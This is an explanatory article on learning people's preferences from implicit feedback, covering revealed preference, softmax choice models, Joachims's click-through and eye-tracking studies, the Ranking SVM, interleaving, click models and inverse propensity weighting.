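# Learning preferences from implicit human feedback: clicks, demonstrations and reward-rational choice

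## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want, usually so that a computer system can act on it. Some of the evidence comes from asking people, but far more comes from watching them, because what they click, demonstrate, correct or switch off depends partly on what they prefer. Economists and psychologists have long inferred preferences from behaviour, and engineers now do so to build search engines, robots and language-model assistants.

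Someone searches the web for "jaguar" and gets two results about the car, followed by one about the animal. The person passes over the first two and clicks the third. The click suggests that the third result looked better to this person than the two above it. It doesn't show that the third page is good, since the person may have picked the least bad option. Even the comparison holds only if the person looked at the first two results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they searched with Google. Before clicking the third result, the students had viewed the second in 82.6% of cases and the first in 73.9%. Preferences inferred from such comparisons mostly agreed with the verdicts of human judges.

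Inferring what people want from what they do is useful because people usually can't write down what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a robot arm that should move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer can assign a weight to each concern and adjust the weights until the arm moves well in two training environments. However, many other weightings produce the same motion in those environments but very different motion in new ones. If the designer raises the weight on efficiency to smooth the path in one environment, the arm may come too close to the person in another.

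*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that only 1–3% of users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and these users may not resemble the rest. Prompting the others more often can make them less satisfied with the product. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also describes direct requests for feedback as disruptive. Behavioural data is cheap and plentiful, and collecting it requires no extra effort from users, but it is harder to interpret, as Joachims and colleagues noted two decades earlier.

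### Rewards, trajectories and features

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position in a room. An action is what the robot or person does next. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the path from the door to the far wall. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

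A reward function gives each outcome or course of behaviour a number, which is higher the more the person wants it. Jeon and colleagues give a number to each whole trajectory, while many textbooks give one to each step and add up the results.

In practice, the reward usually depends on a few measurable properties of the trajectory, called features. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. The features are whether the robot goes on the rug, whether it dirties the rug and whether it reaches the goal. Suppose reaching the goal has a weight of 5 and going on the rug has a weight of −2. A path to the goal that crosses the rug without dirtying it then scores 3, and a path around the rug scores 5. Learning the reward function means finding these weights.

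Engineers working on reinforcement learning typically take the objective as given and look for a good policy, while economists who build structural models take behaviour as given and try to recover the objective (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*). Researchers who learn preferences from what people do also try to recover the objective from behaviour, but they use it for the engineers' purpose of finding a good policy.

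Explicit feedback is a rating or a label, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five, or an answer to "which of these two is better?" Implicit feedback is any other behaviour that carries information about preferences, whether or not the person meant to communicate. Someone who guides a robot's arm through a task gives no rating but intends to teach. Someone who shoves the robot away mainly wants it to move, but the shove also gives information about what it was doing wrong. Jeon and colleagues even include a row of shoes lined up by the front door, because someone must have arranged them, and that is evidence that somebody cares about tidiness.

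Mouse movements also reveal people's preferences, to a limited extent. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 crowd workers as they read responses from language models. Using these recordings, they could predict which of two responses a worker preferred with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone and 50% from random guessing.

### From revealed preference to noisy choice

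In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson gave the classic statement of the idea that choices reveal preferences. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes the core of the theory as a requirement that choices be consistent. A person who chooses A when B is available has revealed a preference for A, and should choose B only when A is unavailable. Economists liked this theory because they could observe purchases but not feelings.

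Samuelson suggested defining preference as choice, with no reference to mental states. Economists have largely not adopted this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006), which itself treats a preference as a person's comparative evaluation of two things. If a preference is an evaluation, a choice is only evidence of it, and people can choose against their preferences, which is impossible under Samuelson's definition.

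Later work turned the consistency requirement into a test. Suppose an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for 5. Two apples and one loaf would have cost 4, so the shopper turned down a cheaper basket. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf for 5 when the first basket would have cost 4. Each basket now counts as better than the other, and no utility function (the economists' name for a reward function) that values more of each good can produce both purchases. Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy (2025) sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, shows that if a finite record of prices and purchases contains no cycle like this, some utility function fits it. The theorem also provides a method for constructing one.

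The result is elegant but of limited use to a learner. One careless purchase can rule out every utility function. When a function does fit, any other function that ranks the baskets in the same order fits equally well, so a learner can't use the data to tell a slight preference from a strong one.

Psychologists and statisticians had meanwhile been modeling choice as probabilistic. Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry followed in 1952 with a model for paired comparisons, which suits games between players of fixed ability whose results vary. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, and the chance that it beats item j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), so a player of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1. Duncan Luce's choice rule of 1959 covers any number of options and makes the probability of choosing each one proportional to its strength.

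Daniel McFadden reached almost the same formula in the 1970s from a different starting point. In his conditional logit model, each person always chooses the option with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only the part of that utility shared by everyone with the same observed characteristics. The rest is personal taste, which the analyst treats as random. If these unseen parts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the share of people who choose each option is proportional to the exponential of its shared utility. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), explains that psychologists attributed the randomness to the chooser, while McFadden attributed it to what the analyst did not know.

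McFadden tested the method by forecasting use of the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) before it opened around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers, modelled their choices and predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. A choice model can evidently predict behaviour well while misjudging what people care about, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn their preferences and not just forecast their behaviour.

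### The softmax choice rule

Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, add a parameter for how reliable the chooser is, and these models become one formula. For an option c with reward r(c),

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the option set, the alternatives the person is assumed to have chosen from. Machine learning calls this the softmax rule and economics calls it the logit. Jeon and colleagues call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the choice settles on the best option. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst.

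When one of two options has a reward higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, so rewards of 0 and 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 100 and 101.

Noise in a person's choices helps show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of their preferences. If they choose A over B 73 times in 100, their choices also show roughly how far apart the two are, because a larger difference in reward would have led them to choose B less often. However, the model multiplies the rewards by the consistency parameter β, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares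 little from one who chooses carelessly, and the analyst has to fix either β or the reward scale by assumption or bring in other evidence.

Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of any two options also does not depend on which other options are available. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take the bus, and the bus company paints every second bus a new colour. If the analyst counts the repainted buses as a third option with the same reward, the formula predicts that a third of commuters will now drive, though in reality half still would. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem with close substitutes in 1960, and McFadden later developed models that relax the restriction.

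Researchers use the softmax rule partly for convenience, but Jeon and colleagues offer a better argument for it, which starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of the many patterns of choice with that average shortfall, softmax has the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumptions. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. In the two-option example, the average shortfall is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. Softmax is therefore a reasonable default for an observer who knows little, though this argument isn't evidence that people choose this way.

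According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Bradley–Terry formula with exponentiated rewards is still the standard way to train a reward model, the component that scores a language model's responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces that use to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used Luce's rule to justify the formula.

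### Updating on a choice

The softmax rule gives the probability of each choice under a given reward function. A learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the choice. Its new belief in a reward function is proportional to its old belief times the probability of the person's choice under that reward function.

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions for the person who searched for "jaguar". Under the first, the person wants the animal, so a page about the animal is worth 1 and a page about the car is worth 0. Under the second, the values are swapped. β is 1, and the learner gives each reward function a probability of one half before the click.

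If the person wants the animal, the chance of a click on the third result is e / (e + 1 + 1), or 0.58, where e is about 2.72. If the person wants the car, it is 1 / (1 + e + e), or 0.16. The click is therefore 3.7 times as likely if the person wants the animal as if they want the car, and the learner's probability that they want the animal rises from 0.50 to 0.79. A second, independent search with the same outcome multiplies the odds by 3.7 again and raises that probability to 0.93.

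The assumed β determines how fast the belief changes. A single click raises it to 0.97 at β = 3 but leaves it at 0.50 at β = 0. As β approaches infinity, each choice rules out every reward function under which another option was better, which leaves no room for mistakes, as in Samuelson's approach. A learner that assumes β = 3 for a person whose true value is 1 will become too confident too quickly. The calculation is easy with two candidates, but real problems have a continuum of possible weights, and the exact calculation is often infeasible. Researchers therefore approximate it or look for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

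The example also assumed that the person considered all three results. If the person never looked at the first one, the click was a choice between two pages. The probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the belief in the animal rises to 0.73 instead of 0.79. On Joachims and colleagues' figures, people have not looked at the first result in about a quarter of clicks on the third, and an ordinary click log does not record which clicks those are.

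## What a click says about a search result

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) explained why counting each click as a vote for the page, the simplest way to use a click log, goes wrong. It also proposed a better way to use the same log. Each log entry contains the query, the ranking the search engine showed, and the links the user clicked. Each link on the results page leads to a server that records the click and forwards the user to the linked page.

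Counting clicks as votes fails because people can only click links they see. Hardly anyone would scroll to the link in position 10,000, even if it were the best page for the query. Joachims cited figures from LASER, an earlier search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER ranked pages in three ways, which people judged to differ substantially in quality. Yet the average position of the clicked links was nearly the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. People seem to have clicked the most promising links among the first ten or so, whether or not those links were good.

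Clicks can show which of two links a person preferred. Joachims gives the example of a search for "support vector machine", a machine-learning method. The user clicked links 1, 3 and 7 of the ten returned. If the user read down the list, link 3 probably looked more relevant than link 2, and link 7 more relevant than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks yield these five preferences. The click on link 1 adds none because no link was above it. The log doesn't show which of the three clicked links the user liked best, or what they would have thought of links 8, 9 and 10, which they may never have seen.

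The general rule is that the user prefers a clicked link to every unclicked link above it. This rule leaves out the results below the last click, whereas propensity weighting and click models estimate the probability that the user saw each result.

All five preferences contradict the order on the screen, as they must under this rule. They can help improve a ranking by showing where it may be wrong. However, a program that reversed every list would satisfy all of them, so a learner needs something else to keep good results at the top.

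### The Ranking SVM

To measure how well two rankings agree, Joachims used Kendall's τ, a standard statistic that compares them pair by pair. If they order P pairs the same way and Q pairs differently, then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and opposite rankings a τ of −1. Suppose one ranking orders five pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another orders them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. They disagree on three of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.4. An ideal search engine would maximize the average τ between its rankings and the ones its users would have preferred. A click log reveals only a few pairs from each preferred ranking, so the learner tries to minimize the number of those pairs it gets wrong.

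Joachims devised an algorithm for this called the Ranking SVM. It gives each page d a score for a query q, written w · Φ(q, d). Φ(q, d) is a list of features, such as how many words the query and the page share, and w is the list of weights to learn. The score plays the part of a reward function. If the user preferred page i to page j, the weights should satisfy

w · Φ(q, dᵢ) > w · Φ(q, dⱼ).

Satisfying as many of these inequalities as possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The Ranking SVM solves an easier problem. It aims for a gap of at least 1 between the two scores and records any shortfall as a "slack" ξ:

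minimise ½ w · w + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w · Φ(q, dᵢ) ≥ w · Φ(q, dⱼ) + 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every known preference.

A pair in the wrong order has a slack above 1, so the total slack is never smaller than the number of pairs in the wrong order. Reducing the total therefore tends to reduce the number of errors. The term ½ w · w keeps the weights small. Without it, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number could widen the gap between any correctly ordered pair to 1, however small the gap was. The constant C sets how much slack counts relative to large weights.

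Suppose each page has two features: how well its title matches the query, and whether Google ranks it in the top ten. The clicked page has 0.9 and 0, and the skipped page has 0.3 and 1. If both weights are 1, the clicked page scores 0.9 and the skipped page 1.3, so the order is wrong and the slack is 1.4. Raising the title weight to 3 changes the scores to 2.7 and 1.9. The order is now right, but the gap is only 0.8, which leaves a slack of 0.2. A weight of 4 removes the slack. Whether the learner raises it that far depends on C and on the preferences from other searches.

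The constraint can also be written as w · (Φ(q, dᵢ) − Φ(q, dⱼ)) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ. An ordinary support vector machine solves the same kind of problem when it separates two classes of points by the widest possible margin, except that each point here is the difference between two pages' feature vectors. This similarity let Joachims adapt existing software. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Like the softmax rule, the Ranking SVM depends only on the difference between two scores, but it doesn't assign a probability to a click.

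Joachims tried the method on Striver, a search engine he built that sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot and re-ranked their combined results. The features included a page's position in each of these engines, the match between the query and the page's title and address, and about 20,000 simple attributes such as the domain name. He ran an offline test on his own searches from October 2001, 112 of which had at least one click. For each clicked page, he also added 50 constraints that placed it above other candidates chosen at random. These constraints kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones, which helped prevent it from simply reversing their order.

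Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on some of the queries and tested it on the rest. As the number of training queries rose to 80, the share of test constraints that the learned ranking violated fell to around 10%. Google and MSNSearch violated substantially more. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because the displayed lists came from those two engines and every preference inferred from a click contradicts the displayed order. Joachims acknowledged that predicting such preferences doesn't show that the new ranking is better for users.

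### Two rankings in one list

An engineer could test which of two rankings users prefer by showing each to a different group and comparing the clicks. This A/B test needs many searches because people and queries vary so much. Joachims instead merged the two rankings into one list, a method now called interleaving. However far down the list users read, they have seen the same number of top links from each ranking, give or take one, so a habit of clicking near the top helps both rankings about equally. The links all look alike, so users can't tell which ranking supplied them.

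Suppose the list for "support vector machine" merged two rankings, A and B. A user who clicked links 1, 3 and 7 must have seen the top four links of both rankings. In Joachims's example, the user clicked three of A's top four links but only one of B's. Both rankings put link 1 first, but only A ranked links 3 and 7 in its top four. A therefore wins this query. The method assumes that people are somewhat more likely to click a more relevant link and that nothing else about the links affects their clicks.

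For the online test, about 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their everyday searches. Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on 260 of their queries and then interleaved the learned ranking with one of three others:

| Learned ranking against | More clicks for the learned ranking | Fewer clicks | Equal | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
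| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The comparison with Toprank is the most informative because Toprank drew on the same five search engines as the learned ranking. It listed every result that any engine ranked first, then every result ranked second, and so on. The learned ranking beat it by 21 queries to 9, which suggests that its win over Google didn't come merely from pooling results.

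The learned weights suited this group. The largest, 0.60, was for the match between the query and the title, and the next, 0.48, was for being in Google's top ten. Pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, got a weight of 0.22, and pages with German web addresses got 0.17. Other users would probably need different weights. Joachims saw this as a reason to tailor search engines to small groups, though smaller groups supply less data.

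Interleaving has since become a standard tool. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) already described it as increasingly popular. The original form can favour one ranking even when clicks are random. Suppose A ranks three pages in the order a, b, c, and B ranks them b, c, a. A click on a counts for A, but a click on b or c counts for B, because B ranks both higher. Someone who clicks one page at random will therefore appear to prefer B two times out of three.

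In *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022) corrected for bias in balanced interleaving and applied the corrected method to billions of queries. In ten experiments, it was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* reports 75 more large experiments in online shopping.

### What searchers look at

The rule that people prefer a clicked link to the skipped links above it assumes that they read down the list. Researchers can't confirm this from a click log, so Joachims and colleagues ran their 2005 eye-tracking study. In its first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates answered ten questions using Google, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the home page of the statistician Michael Jordan, and for the other five, a fact,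 such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. They chose their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page.

For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and obtained usable eye data from 16. A server between the students and Google changed the order of results for some students. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal ranking, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw it in reverse. None of the students suspected manipulation.

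The researchers also needed a standard to check the clicks against. In the first phase, five judges who had not taken part in the searches saw the results of each query in random order and ranked them by how promising they looked from the title, address and short extract that Google displayed. When two judges both ranked one result above another, they agreed on which was better 89.5% of the time. For the second phase, judges ranked the results of all the queries that a student had tried for a question. On this larger task, agreement fell to 82.5%. They also ranked the pages themselves, with 86.4% agreement.

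The students tended to read from top to bottom. They looked at links 1 and 2 almost at once but took noticeably longer to reach link 3. They usually looked through the five or six links that fitted on the screen before scrolling. They looked at far more links above the one they clicked than below it, although about half the time they had seen the link immediately below.

The students' clicks depended on the quality of the results. Reversing the ranking moved the average position of a clicked link from 2.66 to 4.03 and reduced the number of clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64. If students had clicked by position alone, neither figure would have changed.

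### Trust bias and quality bias

Position also mattered. Students looked at links 1 and 2 about equally often but clicked link 1 much more. That could be because Google put the better result first, so Joachims and colleagues separated the cases by which of the two links the judges preferred. With the normal ranking, the judges preferred link 1 on 20 of the results pages where students clicked just one of the two, and students clicked link 1 on 19 of those. The judges preferred link 2 on seven such pages, and students clicked link 2 on only two. If students had gone by relevance alone, they should have clicked the better link at the same rate in either position.

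The swapped ranking gave a similar result. Students who clicked just one of the top two links chose the better one in 15 of 16 cases when it came first and in 7 of 17 when it came second. When the judges rated the two links equal, students clicked only link 1 in 20 cases and only link 2 in 4, counting both the normal and swapped rankings. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias because they thought students trusted Google to put the best result first.

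The evidence that position affected clicks is good, considering how few clicks there were, but the evidence that trust caused the effect is weaker. Students in the first phase had looked at link 2 before clicking link 1 in only 56.8% of cases. Some of them may have chosen link 1 because they never considered link 2, which would be position bias without special trust in Google. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), an extended account of the same study, presents the effect of position as a finding and trust as a conjecture about its cause.

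Clicks also depended on the other results on the page. The researchers numbered each result by its place in the judges' ranking, with 1 for the most relevant, and averaged the numbers of the results that people clicked in the top five positions. The average was 2.67 with the normal or swapped ranking and 3.27 with the reversed ranking. The 2007 article compared only the normal and reversed rankings and found a smaller but still significant difference, 2.10 against 2.45. This effect is called quality bias. When the choice is poor, people click results that they would have passed over on a better page, so a click on a poor page is weaker evidence of a result's quality than a click on a good page.

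### Five rules for reading clicks

Comparing results within a page avoids much of this trouble. We infer a preference only when the user passes over a higher link, despite any trust in the ranking, and it concerns only the results that this user had to choose from. Joachims and colleagues tested five rules for extracting such preferences. The table shows what each rule infers from clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, made in that order, and how often the rule's preferences agreed with the judges'. The first four columns of percentages use judgements of what Google displayed, and the last uses judgements of the pages themselves.

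| Rule | Preferences in the example | Phase 1 | Phase 2, normal | Phase 2, swapped | Phase 2, reversed | Phase 2, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked beats skipped above | 3 over 2; 7 over 2, 4, 5, 6 | 80.8% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| Last clicked beats skipped above | 7 over 2, 4, 5, 6 | 83.1% | 89.7% | 77.9% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| Clicked beats clicked earlier | 3 over 1; 7 over 1, 3 | 67.2% | 75.0% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
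| Clicked beats skipped just above | 3 over 2; 7 over 6 | 82.3% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| Clicked beats next unclicked | 1 over 2; 3 over 4; 7 over 8 | 84.1% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

The 2002 rule, "clicked beats skipped above", agreed with the judges in 80.8% of cases in the first phase. The judges agreed with each other in 89.5% of cases, which is a reasonable ceiling, so clicks came fairly close to what the researchers could have learned by asking. The rule's accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results.

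Using only the last click raised the accuracy to 83.1%, perhaps because people know more about the results by the time they make it. The 2007 article reports that preferences from earlier clicks were right only 67.1% of the time in the first phase. Comparing a clicked link only with the skipped link just above it did not significantly change accuracy, but it produced about a quarter as many preferences per query.

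The rule "clicked beats clicked earlier", which assumes that people click better results as they go along, did badly. With the reversed ranking it was right only 28.6% of the time. Joachims and colleagues suggest that students facing a poor list looked through more of it before their first click, so that click was already well informed. However, the rule produced few preferences, and the 28.6% figure has a margin of error of 27.5 percentage points.

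"Clicked beats next unclicked" had the highest accuracy in the first phase, at 84.1%, but this is partly an artefact. The rule always places a higher link above a lower one, so it always matches the ranking on the screen. Google's ranking was usually sensible, so the rule would often be right even if clicks carried no information. If a user had blindly clicked link 1 for every query, the rule would still have been 62.4% accurate. A learner would also gain little from these preferences, because they never contradict the existing ranking.

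The reversed ranking is a harder test of this rule, because preferences that follow the displayed order then contradict Google's ranking. The rule was still right 70.0% of the time, better than chance, so some of the information is real. For "clicked beats skipped above", the normal ranking is the harder test. There the rule always contradicts a sensible ranking, and random clicks would have given it an accuracy below 50%, so its 80.8% is stronger evidence than the figure alone suggests.

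For most of the rules, agreement with the judges was slightly lower when they judged whole pages. Agreement with "clicked beats skipped above" in the second phase fell from 83.1% to 78.2%. This makes sense, because people decide what to click before they see the page. The one exception was "clicked beats clicked earlier", where agreement rose from 46.9% to 64.3%. A student who opened a disappointing page could return to the list and choose a better one, so a later click sometimes reflects what the student learned from an earlier page.

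### Reformulated queries

Clicks on a single results page can only show preferences among the results listed there, usually those near the top, so they can't reveal a better page that the engine left out. In the second phase, students tried an average of 2.2 queries per question, and about 40% of the queries received no clicks. The 2007 article therefore looked for preferences between the results of successive queries. Someone might search for "oed", click nothing, then search for "oxford english dictionary" and click a result. The click suggests this page would also have been a good answer to "oed", even if those letters appear nowhere on it.

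The most accurate rules used queries without clicks. Joachims and colleagues assumed that a student who clicked nothing had at least looked at the top two results and rejected them. If the student clicked a result after a later query, that result should be better than both of the rejected ones. The judges agreed in 84.2% of cases, and in 84.5% when they judged whole pages.

Part of that accuracy comes from the students learning to write better queries. The judges preferred Google's top result for a later query to its top result for an earlier one in 69.4% of the pairs on which they had a preference, regardless of what the student clicked. The rules should therefore have to exceed about 69% accuracy, not 50%, to show that the clicks add information.

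Other comparisons between queries worked less well. When a student skipped a result for one query and then clicked one for a later query, the clicked result was better in 84.5% of cases with the normal ranking but in only 54.6% with the reversed ranking. The researchers suggest this is because students could no longer see the earlier list and had to compare the results from memory. Comparing clicked results from different queries was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

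The researchers knew which queries belonged together because they had set the questions. A search engine has to infer this, for example from shared words and the time between queries. Earlier work on Cornell's library website suggested that a program could do this accurately, but it was unclear whether that would be true across the web.

### Small samples and an old results page

These accuracies all come from a few dozen students at one university using one search engine. The students were young and searched the web often, and the 2007 article warns that less experienced people might behave quite differently. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if every preference were independent, although a single search can produce several and each student contributed many searches.

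A later experiment suggests that the effect of position varies. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated a related 2007 study by Bing Pan and colleagues, in which students had favoured the top results even when these were less relevant. In 2016, 25 German students were shown results in normal, swapped and reversed order. The result Google ranked first drew about 80% of first clicks when shown first, about 55% when shown second and about half when shown last. Relevance influenced the students' clicks more than position did, though position had more influence on where they looked.

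Search users may have become more discerning in those ten years, but there are other explanations. Most of the German students were studying library and information science or related subjects, and some may have taken courses on web searching. They also judged the relevance of the results themselves, right after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this more valid than using outside judges, but people may rate a result higher because they have just clicked it.

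The results page has also changed since Joachims and colleagues studied a plain list of about ten links, with the advertisements removed. Google now often places an AI-written answer above the list. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eyes of 36 people using such pages. Participants spent 59% of their time looking at results on the AI answer and 9% on link 1, compared with 31% on link 1 in an earlier study of pages with only links. Below the answer, people still looked at and clicked the links in much the same pattern as before, with link 1 getting the most attention and the most clicks.

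When someone clicks a link further down, the links they skipped may still be informative. Searches without a click have become harder to interpret, because the click log looks the same whether someone finds what they need in an AI answer or gives up.

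## Correcting for results the user never saw

The rule "clicked beats skipped above" skews the evidence because it can only produce preferences that contradict the order on the screen. Suppose ten people search for a phrase, nine of them prefer page A to page B, and the search engine shows A first. The nine click A, which produces no preference because no result is above it. The tenth skips A and clicks B, so the log yields one preference for B over A and none for A over B. A learner trained on these preferences will put B first.

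The alternative is to go back to counting clicks, but correct each count for the chance that people saw the result. This requires a click model, a set of assumptions about how people read a results page and decide what to click.

### Two click models

In the position-based model, a user clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant. The chance of examining it depends only on its rank k, and the chance of finding it relevant depends only on the query q and the page d:

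P(click) = P(examined | k) × P(relevant | q, d).

Relevance is a probability because people who type the same words may want different things. The first factor represents position bias, which the eye-tracking study had documented.

Nick Craswell and colleagues described a different reader in 2008. In their cascade model, as Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, summarise it, the user reads from the top, clicks the first relevant result and leaves. The chance of a click at rank k is therefore the chance that result k is relevant and none of the results above it are:

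P(click at k) = γₖ × (1 − γ₁) × … × (1 − γₖ₋₁),

where γₖ is the chance that the result at rank k is relevant. Suppose the top three results have chances of 30%, 20% and 50%. The user reaches the third with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and clicks it with probability 0.28. If a better page with a 90% chance takes the top spot, the probability of a click on the third result falls to 0.04. The position-based model would predict no change. The cascade model captures this competition between results, but it can't explain why anyone clicks twice.

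Researchers had mostly used click models to estimate how relevant each page is to each query. That usually requires many people to type the same query, which rarely happens when people search their own email or use unusual phrases. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) instead used a click model only to calculate how likely a user was to have seen the result they clicked.

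### Inverse propensity weighting

This probability is called the click's propensity. Dividing each click by its propensity makes up for the users who would have clicked on the result but never saw it.

Suppose an engine answers the same query 1,000 times, with page A at rank 1 and page B at rank 3. Everyone examines rank 1, and 30% of users find A relevant, so A gets 300 clicks. Only 40% examine rank 3, and half of users find B relevant, so B gets 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200 clicks. A has more clicks, but B scores higher after weighting, which divides each page's clicks by the share of users who examined its rank. A's weighted count is 300 / 1 = 300, and B's is 200 / 0.4 = 500. These are the numbers of users who would have found each page relevant if everyone had examined both.

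The general argument takes only a few lines. Let r(y) be 1 if result y is relevant to this user and 0 if it isn't. Let o(y) be 1 if the user examined it and 0 otherwise, and let p(y) be the probability that o(y) is 1. One way to score a new ranking is to add up the ranks it gives to the relevant results, so that lower totals are better:

Δ = Σ rank(y) · r(y).

The learner can't calculate this sum, because it doesn't know r(y) for results the user never examined. It can calculate a weighted sum over the clicked results, for which o(y) and r(y) are both 1:

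Δ̂ = Σ o(y) · r(y) · rank(y) / p(y).

On average o(y) equals p(y), which cancels the p(y) underneath:

E[Δ̂] = Σ p(y) · r(y) · rank(y) / p(y) = Σ r(y) · rank(y) = Δ.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The ranks come from the new ranking and the propensities from the old one, so a log collected under one ranking can be used to score another that no user has seen. The estimate also doesn't require knowing whether the user saw the unclicked results, since those add nothing to the sum.

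In the example, keeping A first and B third gives a weighted total of 300 × 1 + 500 × 3 = 1,800. Swapping them gives 500 × 1 + 300 × 3 = 1,400, which is lower and therefore better. With raw clicks the totals would be 900 and 1,100, so the learner would keep the worse order.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) lists three assumptions behind this proof: the click model is true, the propensities are known, and none of them is zero. If nobody ever examines rank 50, it has no clicks to weight. The propensities must also depend only on things the log records. If people in a hurry read fewer results and also want different pages, a single propensity for each rank will be wrong for them and for everyone else.

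Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose people always click a relevant result they have examined, but also click an irrelevant one 10% of the time. A's weighted count rises from 300 to 370 and B's from 500 to 550. Both counts are too high, but their order is still right. Joachims and colleagues prove that the order stays right in general as long as the error rates are the same at every rank.

They built the weights into the Ranking SVM. The learner compares each clicked result with every other candidate for the query, including those ranked below it, and divides the slack by the propensity of the click. A click on the first result now counts in favour of keeping it first, so the preferences no longer all contradict the displayed order.

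With little data, weighting can produce an estimate that is far off, even though it is right on average. If the chance of examining a result is 1%, a single click on it counts as 100, so one stray click can outweigh many ordinary ones. A common remedy is to set a minimum propensity, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias.

Joachims and his co-authors simulated clicks on Yahoo queries whose results people had already labelled for relevance. About a third of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant results. An unweighted Ranking SVM hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, while the weighted one approached the performance of a ranker trained on all the labels. With few clicks, the unweighted version did better. Somewhat inaccurate propensities could still help if the errors overestimated the small ones. Underestimating them did more harm because it gave the rarest clicks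 too much weight.

### Measuring how often people look

An engine can estimate the propensities by occasionally swapping two results. Suppose people click a page in 30% of searches when it is at rank 1 and in 12% when the engine moves it to rank 3. The page is equally relevant in both places, so under the position-based model people examine rank 3 40% as often as rank 1. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

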